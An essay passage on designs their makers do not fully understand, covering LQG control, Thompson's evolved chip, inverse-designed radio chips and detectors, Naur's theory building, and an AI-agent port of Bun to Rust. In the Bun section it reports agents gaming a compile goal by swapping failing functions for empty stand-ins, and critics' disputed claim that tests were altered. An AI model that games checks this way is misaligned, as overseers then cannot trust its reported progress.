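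To find the problem, someone had to ask what would happen if an assumption were slightly false. Checking the proof again would not have helped, and a proof-checking program would have accepted it. In the terms used for the multiplication shortcut, engineers knew the steps of LQG and had a proof of its results, but they did not know where it would fail or what a change would do.

Doyle's result rules out any margin guaranteed for all LQG designs, but many individual designs have good margins. Doyle concluded that LQG designers, like their more traditional colleagues, had to test each design's margins. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a way to calculate how much mismatch a particular LQG design can tolerate, even though no amount is tolerable for all designs.

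The older guarantee is still useful when its conditions are met. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) describes a flight controller that combines a linear-quadratic regulator with an observer that estimates disturbances. The observer adds nothing to the loop at the command inputs, so the regulator's usual stability margins still apply there at every flight condition. They do not apply at the sensors, and the aircraft loses stability if the yaw-rate signal becomes about 40 times too strong.

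### Designing for a set of plants

At the end of his paper, Doyle suggested a first repair, which was to replace the optimal estimator with one designed for fictitious noise. Suppose the designer of his example system keeps the same regulator but pretends that the disturbance enters only where the command does and is a million times as strong as the sensor noise. The gain can then triple or fall by 70% without loss of control. The new estimator is less accurate under the real noise, since it is optimal for noise that does not exist. Engineers developed this idea into a method called loop transfer recovery.

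Robust control, which developed over the next few years, includes the model's possible errors in the design problem. The designer specifies a set of plants instead of a single one, for instance every plant whose response differs from the model's by at most 5% for slow motions and 50% for fast ones. The controller has to keep all of them stable.

A control loop stays stable despite errors in its model if no error can sustain itself by travelling round the loop. If the model is wrong by 20% at some frequency, and the rest of the loop amplifies the resulting signal less than five times, the signal comes back smaller than it started and dies out. In Doyle's example the loop amplifies a constant signal a hundred times, so this condition holds only for errors below 1%. An LQG design minimises an average over all frequencies, so it may accept a very high peak in amplification at one of them. In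 1981 George Zames introduced H∞ (pronounced "H-infinity") control, which limits the peak itself. In 1982 Doyle introduced a measure, μ, for plants with several separate sources of error.

The problem still occurs at LIGO, the observatory that first recorded gravitational waves. Each of its detectors has more than 300 controllers to keep its parts in position, and engineers tune most of them by hand. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated LQG controllers for one of the mirror angles, to reduce the noise that the control system adds. All of them had phase margins below 10°, where 30° is the usual minimum, and in the worst one, the loop's response peaked at about 70 times its value for steady signals. LIGO's optics drift, so none of these controllers was usable. MacMillan and McCuller then minimised the noise again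 with a limit on the peak, and got controllers that were similar to the hand-made ones but provably optimal under that limit.

Robust control offers a guarantee only for the errors that the designer thought to include. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture on robust control has the theme "You get what you ask for!", which describes both the method's appeal and its limit. Designing for a larger set of plants gives more protection but usually makes the controller more sluggish, and the designer cannot work out from the mathematics how wrong the model is.

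The theory allowed for errors in the plant but assumed that the controller would be built exactly as designed, although in practice engineers have to round its coefficients. This omission caused an argument in the 1990s. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples in which tiny changes to the coefficients of controllers designed by H∞, μ and other methods caused instability. P. M. Mäkilä objected, in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), that the effect was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different criterion would remove the fault. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, showed that the measure of fragility could be much too pessimistic. These replies make the problem smaller, but Mäkilä's remedy still depends on the designer knowing to ask for it.

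### Stein and the moving of dirt

In 1989, Gunter Stein of Honeywell gave a lecture called *Respect the Unstable* at a conference of control engineers in Tampa, and a magazine for the profession printed it in 2003. He complained of an "increasing worship of abstract mathematical results" and a neglect of their physical consequences. But Stein also valued theory. According to Safonov and Fan, he had brought together the Honeywell team, including Doyle and Safonov, that did much of the early work on robust control.

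His main tool was a result by Hendrik Bode, an earlier engineer, about a quantity called sensitivity. At each frequency, the sensitivity S is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. Feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. If the plant and the controller are each stable by themselves, and neither can respond to arbitrarily fast signals, then

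∫₀^∞ ln S dω = 0,

where ω is frequency and ln the natural logarithm. Any improvement at some frequencies has to be paid for at others. Stein (2003) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

Suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies from 0 to 1. That removes ln 10, or about 2.3, units of dirt. If the designer spreads this dirt evenly from 1 to 10, ln S there is 2.3/9, and disturbances become 29% larger. The designer can't spread it thinly over an infinite range, because no one knows how a real machine behaves at very high frequencies well enough to control it there.

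If an unstable plant runs away like e^(pt), the integral is πp instead of zero, so control must amplify disturbances more overall. For a broomstick of length L with its weight at the top, p is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a short stick falls faster. Stein assumed people can make useful corrections up to about two cycles a second. Even if they spread the amplification evenly over that range, every disturbance in it will more than double with a one-metre stick and grow about twelvefold with a ten-centimetre stick, which is why nobody can balance a pencil on a fingertip for long.

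Stein's best example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable to improve efficiency at high speed. At low speed p reached 6 per second, so a small error in pitch would double in about an eighth of a second. The structure and the computers limited useful control to frequencies below 40 radians per second. The instability contributed π × 6, or about 19 units, and the desired performance at low frequencies added another 3. Spread over 40 radians per second, these 22 units give a sensitivity of at least e^0.55, or about 1.7, which is too high to meet the military's required phase margin of 45°.

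The calculation takes one line, and its result holds for every controller. Several teams nevertheless used advanced design software to look for an acceptable controller, and discovered only late, after heated arguments, that none existed. The aircraft flew under a special exemption from the rules and completed 374 test flights without incident.

His other examples are more dramatic but support his complaint about mathematics less well. The Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the controller, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Standard linear theory, robust or not, leaves out the actuators' top speed, so these crashes at least involve a missing assumption. At Chernobyl in 1986, more steam in the reactor at low power strengthened the reaction, which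 made more steam. Written rules forbade sustained operation in that range, but the operators could switch off the safety circuits, and the control rods then moved too slowly to stop the rise in power. People there failed to respect an unstable plant, but Stein's account doesn't suggest that they did so because they focused too much on mathematics.

A mathematician could also reply that it took mathematics to find the fault in LQG. The submarine simulation showed that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the theory, the model or a careless choice of weights. Doyle settled that question with two pages of algebra. In 1979 he used another example to show that the practice of testing one loop at a time can give a misleading picture of the margins. Bode's integral, which Stein himself proposed as a remedy, is also a theorem, and Stein recalled meeting it only once as a student, in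 an optional reading.

I think both sides are right, because they are talking about different things. Stein objected to engineers who accept a formula's output without asking what the formula left out, and Doyle showed how to find out. An LQG controller consists of only a few equations, so he could put one unknown number, m, into them and trace its effect through to the result.

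## Circuits and detectors designed by search

Engineers derive an LQG controller from equations, but they can also get a working design without deriving it at all. They decide what the design should do and how to score a candidate, and a program then produces candidates, keeps those that score well, varies them and scores the results. The program needs no theory of why one candidate is better than another, and its users may never acquire one. (Engineers train neural networks in a similar way, by adjusting a network's numbers to improve a score.)

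An evolutionary algorithm is a search program that imitates natural selection. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used one to design a circuit directly on a physical chip. He presented the work at a conference in 1996, and *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes it.

### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing bits into the chip's memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell had 18 bits, which set the simple logical operation it performed and what it passed to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits therefore specified a whole circuit, and there are about 10⁵⁴² such strings.

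The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kHz from one of 10 kHz, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock would make this easy. The input is high for 500 microseconds at a time in the slower tone and for 50 in the faster one, so a clock that ticks every microsecond would count to 500 or to 50. But Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

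The program started with 50 random strings. To score one, it reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each pitch, in random order. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches, regardless of which was higher, so a circuit whose output didn't depend on pitch scored about zero. Scoring took five seconds per circuit, or about four minutes for all 50.

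The program then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. For each of the other 49 places, it chose parents at random with a bias towards high scores, so that the best circuit could expect twice as many offspring as one in the middle of the ranking. Seven times out of ten, it cut two parents at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. Finally, it flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits at random. For example, the six-bit parents 110010 and 001101, cut in the middle, give 110101, and flipping the fifth bit gives 110111. The program then loaded the 50 new strings onto the chip in turn.

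Thompson's main contribution to the design was the score. In earlier experiments he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Those runs failed, probably because a slight improvement in a circuit did not raise its score. He also had to calibrate the score so that circuits that merely connected the input to the output got zero. Without this correction, small measurement errors gave those circuits a lead that no other circuit could overcome.

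The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the slow tone but still copied the fast one. At generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that, Thompson wrote, would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and he let the program run to 5,000 without seeing further change. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

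### The cells without a connection

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson had a program hold the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and keep each change that did not impair the circuit's performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output, through wires or other cells, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. The effect was small for most of these cells but severe for one, even though the value he fixed was not passed on to anything. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

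The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. At 31°C it separated the two tones by a wide margin. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. He later cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the output for the slow tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts. The circuit had worked perfectly over the roughly ten-degree range that occurred during the run, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more.

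Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. A different member of the final population performed almost perfectly there, and after 100 more generations the program had restored perfect performance. Performance also fell when Thompson loaded the circuit onto another chip of the same type.

### How the circuit kept time

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent considerable effort finding out how the circuit worked. They noticed that its output changed only immediately after the input went from high to low, and that it gave the right answer even after a single pulse. Within 200 billionths of a second of the end of a pulse, the circuit had somehow distinguished a long pulse from one a tenth as long.

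Thompson and Layzell found no evidence for the obvious explanation, that something in the circuit kept changing while the input was high and its final state showed how much time had passed. Every loop in the circuit settled into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse, and the chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level. They built a detector for electrical blips too short to see from outside the chip, and it detected none. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy they built from separate chips.

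Thompson and Layzell did learn what happened after the pulse. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate, slightly differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the rest turns this difference into a steady output. They could reproduce this second stage in simulation. The unconnected cells affected the circuit because they lay on or beside the paths of these signals and slightly changed their delays. But they could not say what physical property of the chip stored the length of the pulse while the circuit was at rest. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere the chip's designers had not intended to store charge.

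Even this incomplete explanation was useful. An evolved circuit may pass every five-second test and still misbehave once a week, and no practical test would reveal this. Thompson and Layzell could argue that such a fault was very unlikely in this circuit, because each high half-cycle of the input returned the whole circuit to the same state, so problems could not build up. Their analysis supported this conclusion better than thousands of further tests would have.

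### What design rules are for

The circuit looked absurd because it broke the rules of digital design. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input. Its output passes through intermediate voltages but soon settles near one of two, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. They can safely treat the gate as having only two states as long as nothing uses the output before it settles. Designers therefore let a signal loop back to the gate it came from only at particular moments, usually the ticks of a clock.

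An engineer who follows this rule can ignore voltages and use ordinary logic to work out what a circuit does. Without the rule, according to Thompson, a designer would need equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon on the chip, and would have to consider all of them at every stage. Because that is not feasible, people break a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts affect each other, and then treat each group of parts as a single part of something larger. The rules exclude many circuits that would work, but the remaining ones are easier to reason about.

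Thompson's program did not need this help, because it measured each circuit instead of predicting what it would do. The program kept any physical effect that raised the score, including effects that the chip's makers regarded as a nuisance. The resulting circuit was very small, probably much smaller than a person would have designed for the same task, though Thompson admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

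The rules also make a circuit portable. If a gate's output only has to be closer to one voltage than to another, small differences between chips or in temperature usually have no effect. Thompson's circuit relied on such differences. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, in the hope of evolving circuits that worked on all of them. As in robust control, the designer would have to anticipate the variations.

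De Jong and De Haro assume that nobody could design a working artefact that was unintelligible to its designer. Thompson's circuit seems to be a counterexample. They could reply that Thompson designed the search, which he certainly understood well, and not the circuit. But then the circuit has no designer, and its user is no better off. Layzell and Jon Bird later evolved a set of oscillators, and Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that many of these also resisted analysis.

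### Radio chips

Chips that send and receive radio signals contain metal structures such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters. At high frequencies, the exact shape of the metal determines how it affects the signal. Designers usually start from a layout of standard elements and adjust it through trial, experience and many simulations, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton. The group instead uses inverse design, in which the user specifies the electrical behaviour and a program searches for a shape that produces it.

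In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published a general version of the method, which James (2025) describes as combining deep learning with electromagnetic design. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that it reduces weeks of skilled work to hours. Sengupta said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He has since written that one amplifier's layout looked like a QR code. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports the designers' own comparison, in which their prototypes had more bandwidth and power and were more efficient than the best existing silicon circuits.

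Other groups have built and measured such chips. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* describes amplifiers whose metal layers and transistor sizes were chosen by an algorithm with very little human intervention. Their power-added efficiency is over 30%, meaning that they add more than 30% of the supply's power to the radio signal. They produce about 54 milliwatts from an area of less than a tenth of a square millimetre. Researchers at the University of Southern California have also announced an algorithmic design method. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, credits it with designs that traditional engineering could never reach, though it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

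Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, combine a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm to design an amplifier's output structure, which they divide into pixels that are either metal or empty. In methods of this type, the network learns from simulated examples to predict quickly how a pattern will behave, and the evolutionary algorithm uses these predictions to score candidate patterns. From 1.9 to 2.5 GHz, the amplifier they built converted 51% to 63% of the power supplied to its transistors into radio output at peak power, and 48% to 54% at a quarter of the peak. A single metal pattern combines the power of the amplifier's two branches, matches them to the load, and corrects their timing, so presumably nobody could identify which pixels do the matching.

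This is a milder ignorance than that of Thompson, who did not know which physical effect his circuit used. Maxwell's equations describe how radio waves behave around metal, and an engineer can simulate any of these patterns before making it. But people lack a short explanation of why a given pattern works that would let them predict the effect of changing it. This may matter little during design, because the program can produce a new pattern in a few hours if the customer wants another frequency band. An explanation would be more useful for finding out why a finished chip failed.

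### Gravitational-wave detectors

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari searched for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors of a gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm of the detector relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the detector registers this change in the laser light returning from the arms. Their 2023 paper, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which *Physical Review X* published in April 2025, estimates that just ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways.

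Trying the arrangements one by one would have taken too long, so the researchers turned the choice of layout into a problem of adjusting numbers. They began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, with up to 463 adjustable quantities. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program, called Urania, could remove or restore a mirror by gradually changing how much light passed through it. Urania ran a thousand such adjustments in parallel, kept the best designs in a pool, and periodically deleted components that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

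A simulator scored every candidate at 100 frequencies. When it used fewer frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and nowhere else. Thompson's circuits with the input wired to the output had got their scores in much the same way.

The search produced more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's settings for the same purpose. The best design for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far should record about 69 times as many events, because it covers that much more space. For supernovae, the best design was 1.6 times as sensitive on average, which would mean nearly four times as many events.

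All these gains are simulated, and nobody has built one of the detectors. The main search left out the random thermal motion of the mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated it for the designs they had simplified, they found far too much in those with very short cavities. They had to repeat the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists effects still missing from the model, including noise from the mirrors' suspensions and from the system that keeps the mirrors aligned. Some beam splitters would also have to meet their specifications to within about 0.1%. As with LQG, good scores on the model do not show how the designs would perform if the model is wrong.

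### Explaining a design afterwards

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari called the first designs "really not comprehensible by people" and said they had no sense of symmetry. The team simplified some of them, partly by program and partly by hand, and spent months working out what one was doing. They recognised in it a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

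The idea behind it takes only a few lines. Laser light fluctuates randomly both in intensity and in phase, the position of its wave crests. Call these fluctuations a and b, and let s be the change of phase that a gravitational wave causes. Light also pushes on the mirrors. When the intensity rises, the mirrors move a little, and this shifts the phase as well. The phase of the light that comes out is then

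b − Ka + s,

where K is the strength of the push. If a and b are equally large and independent, and K is 3, the total noise is √(1 + 3²), or about 3.2 times what it would be without the push. But a is still present in the intensity of the outgoing light. If the detector reads the phase plus K times the intensity, it gets

(b − Ka + s) + Ka = b + s,

and the noise from the push cancels. The difficulty is that K is larger at low frequencies, so each frequency needs a different mixture. In Urania's design for general use, the light passes through an extra cavity three kilometres long, which alters the mixture from one frequency to the next.

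Krenn and colleagues tested this explanation on the simulated detector. Fluctuations of intensity had almost no effect on the reading at any frequency, as expected if the noise cancels. The design also sends a little light from the long cavity back into the arms, and they found that without this light the detector would be 1.4 times less sensitive at 30 Hz. For the supernova design, they gave every mirror infinite mass so that light could not move it. The signal became about a thousand times weaker while the noise changed little, which showed that the push of light on the mirrors amplified the signal. Nobody could test Thompson's circuit this way, because no simulation reproduced it.

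Adhikari's first impression was wrong about at least three designs, the ones that the paper explains. Hanks writes in *The Debrief* that the rest of the collection contains many tricks that are still baffling. The three may also have been easier to explain than most, since each uses effects that specialists already knew in some form. Simplifying a design can also make it less sensitive. The neutron-star design lost half of its sensitivity when the researchers simplified it, which reduces the volume of space it covers to an eighth.

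Krenn's earlier work on small experiments with light is also evidence that people can understand such designs. In 2021 his student Sören Arlt used a program to look for a simpler way to entangle two photons that have never met, which means linking their quantum states. Krenn was sure the result was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right and that the program had combined ideas from two areas of optics. In December 2024 physicists in Nanjing reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

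How hard such designs are to understand depends partly on the program that finds them. According to Scientific American, Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand an experiment found by their first program, MELVIN, but hardly any time to understand one found by its successor, THESEUS. Sengupta told the press that humans cannot really understand his chips, but this may therefore depend on the circuits being shown as pixels, and people might understand them in some other form. Finding out would take a serious attempt to explain one of the chips.

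Krenn said that once his group understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could generalise it immediately, without another search. Thompson did not know what his circuit was relying on, and he had to run the program for another 100 generations to move the circuit to another part of the same chip.

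## Large programs that no one fully understands

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because no person had chosen its connections. In an ordinary program, somebody chose every line, usually for a reason they could have given at the time. But many people work on a large program, and they forget their reasons or leave. The lines also affect one another in ways that nobody planned.

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Early in 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Someone reading a thousand lines a day would need about a year and a half to read it all, and by then their colleagues would have changed much of what they had read. A change to one file can in principle break any other, so there are just over a million pairs of files that could affect each other.

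*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), lists a typical fault. To send a network message, Bun recorded where the message was in memory and sent it a moment later. JavaScript lets a user supply an object in place of a number or piece of text, and that object can run the user's own code when Bun converts it. If the conversion happened between these two steps and the user's code freed the memory holding the message, Bun then read memory it no longer had any right to. The conversion rule and the sending function are each sensible on their own, and a programmer could see the danger only by considering them together.

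### Naur's two compiler teams

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program in their own minds, and that the program's text is a by-product. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to the matters it deals with and why each part is as it is, and they can see where a requested feature fits.

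Suppose that a shop's program rounds the tax on each item before adding, so that three items with a tax of 10.4 pence each are charged 30 pence, whereas rounding the total would give 31. The code shows that the program does this, but not whether the law requires it or a programmer merely found it convenient. A comment could explain the choice, but nobody can write down answers to every question that later programmers will ask. Naur had a further reason for doubting documents. To add a feature, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does, and he thought that no set of rules could capture this sense of resemblance.

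Naur's main evidence was a story about a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different machine, so group A gave them the full text with notes, a written discussion of the design, and personal advice. When group B sent back its proposals for the additions, several major ones made no use of facilities built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that, in his words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

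Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people keep running it. He recommended that new programmers learn by working with those who have the theory. If none of those people are left, he thought it better to give a new team the original problem than to have them revive the old program text.

The story is one case, and group A judged group B's work. Group B's patches may well have worked, since Naur's complaint was about their effect on later changes. *Holding A Theory*, an essay by a disappointed admirer of Naur, says that its writer first took him to mean that a program carries its theory in its own structure, but found on rereading that he refuses to say this and treats the program as a "dead residue". Many programs have survived a complete change of maintainers, which suggests that a careful reader can recover more from a well-made text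 than Naur allowed. But group B shows that even motivated readers can miss what the documents contain.

### Weizenbaum and Perrow

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had described the same loss of knowledge nine years earlier, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that teams build very large programs over many years, and that by the time an organisation comes to depend on one, most of the original programmers have left and no single person or small group understands how it works inside. People keep patching it, and Weizenbaum feared that nobody would take responsibility for decisions based on its output.

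Weizenbaum, however, moved too quickly from nobody understanding the whole to nobody being able to answer for it. Someone fixing Bun's message function needed to know that function and one rule of JavaScript, and could ignore almost all of the other half a million lines. Every day, programmers fix systems they don't fully understand. Weizenbaum's worry has more force when a fault involves several parts, because the person fixing it must first work out which parts to look at.

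*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, examines faults of this kind. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators don't expect and can't easily see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that operators have little time to step in. In a system with both properties, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, whatever anyone does. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds new ways for parts to interact.

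The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that people had already understood this combination. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water too early. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, the accident could have been avoided, and the problem was closer to the one Naur described, because the knowledge existed but the people who needed it didn't have it.

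### Porting Bun in eleven days

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to specify where the program releases memory it no longer needs. If the programmer forgets, the program wastes memory, and if the program releases the same memory twice, it may crash. In Rust, another language, the compiler inserts most of these releases itself and rejects many of the mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand, and that they could do nothing else for Bun's users during that time.

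In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with AI agents. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he has a stake in the success he describes. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust's, and had it write a guide. The agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last, which the Zig programmers had mostly had to remember.

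After a trial on three files, Sumner had up to 64 agents working at once. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for errors and another applied the corrections. Sumner gave the reviewing agents only the changed text and told them to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code had compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers noticed that it released a block of memory immediately after passing it to another library, which would use it a moment later.

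None of the code ran at first, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner had asked the agents to get everything to compile, and some of them replaced the functions causing trouble with empty stand-ins, which compile. Similarly, the detector designs had met their target while being sensitive only at the tested frequencies. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and within hours the stand-ins stopped appearing. The agents then worked through the failing tests until Bun passed its whole test suite on every platform, and on 14 May Sumner merged more than a million lines of new code. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

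This test suite was his main evidence that the new program was correct. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and checked Bun's behavior from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. Sumner also read a good deal of the code, with the Zig and Rust side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He can't have read all of it, because a million lines in 11 days is more than one line a second, day and night.

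Sumner kept the new program's structure as close to the old one as he could, so he thinks anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code. This is a sensible precaution on Naur's view, because Group B went wrong when it had to decide how to extend a design, and Sumner left the agents as few such decisions as possible. He and his colleagues still had their theory of Bun, and most of it applied to the new code.

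### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant different things.

In Zig, for example, a programmer can put a function call inside an assertion, which is a check that some condition holds. The old code used such a call to update the list of files that a web page should reload after a change. The agents translated the assertion into a similar-looking one in Rust. But Rust leaves this kind of assertion out of the finished program, so the update disappeared along with the check. The development build keeps these assertions, so it worked correctly.

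Another fault came from a temporary value that was never replaced. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the old code made room for 2,048 names in each. An agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying that a later stage should replace it. This lowered the limit on stored names from 8.4 million to 270,272. The port still passed the tests, but some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed on them. As with the shortcut for multiplying by 11, the tests had not included the cases that failed. The comment also contained the information needed to prevent the fault, as the text had for group B.

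Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, raises a more general objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that had missed so many faults in the old code should be enough to check a million new lines. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and Rust's compiler excludes many of the memory faults that the tests had missed. But the compiler relaxes its checks in code marked "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the new program in July. Users also rely on behaviour that nobody thought to test. For example, the old code ignored an odd byte at the end of certain text files, while the first Rust version stopped with an error.

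Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports other critics' complaints that someone had altered tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Both claims could be true, and settling the matter would require comparing the old and new tests.

### After the merge

Bun's users then waited three months for an official release. On 27 July, Lockwood noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that there had been none since 12 May, an unusually long gap for the project. He also found that the number of open changes proposed by Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. He calculated that running the automatic checks on them one after another would take 86 days. Reading them, at only twenty minutes each, would take a person 825 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Some of the proposals were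 probably duplicates or abandoned attempts, so these figures don't measure how much unread code ended up in Bun, but they do show how quickly agents can produce more changes than people can read.

The new version was already in wide use by then. Anthropic had put it into Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison independently checked part of this and found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his own computer (Willison, 2026). Prisma, a company that runs other people's programs on Bun, repeated a test for a memory leak. The old version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes for all 4,096. A fault that had left Prisma's database connections stuck after a pause also did not reappear.

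The official release on 20 August fixes over 2,900 issues, counted since version 1.3, and uses up to 35% less memory, according to Bun (2026). These gains are not all due to Rust, since the team also changed how Bun manages memory, and Kelley argues that it could have made some of the other improvements in Zig. An update on 4 September fixed 202 issues, according to *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026). Bun published another the next day, partly to repair a fault that the first update had introduced. Frequent repairs are normal for a program of this size. Nobody outside the project seems to have counted how many of the faults came from the port, so the 19 known in July is a minimum.

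### What people learn from code they did not write

Sumner knew Bun before the agents rewrote it, but a programmer who lets an AI system write a program from the start may never form a theory of it. Some programmers call this lack of understanding "comprehension debt" or "cognitive debt", which is close to Jonathan Zittrain's idea of intellectual debt.

In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn to use a programming library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The developers who had used AI averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.738 standard deviations, with a 0.010 probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average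 developer with AI would have done worse than about 77% of those without it. The AI users did not finish significantly faster.

The developers who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest, and those who asked it to explain things did better. The developers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the comparison between styles of use as observational. Asking for explanations may protect understanding, or perhaps the more curious developers asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

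Studies outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* finds that newer groups of users practise differently from older ones. The difference is consistent with AI help, but the paper does not establish that AI is the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that students did much better on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. Exams differ from assignments in many other ways, so this gap proves little. The paper recommends that future studies test people some time later, without help, and on problems unlike the ones they practised.

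The trial was about learning a small library in a single sitting. It didn't measure whether a team can maintain a large program that AI wrote for it, which would take months to study. The trial may make the problem look smaller than it is, because every participant at least tried to complete the task and could have read all of the code.

### Doing without the author's memory

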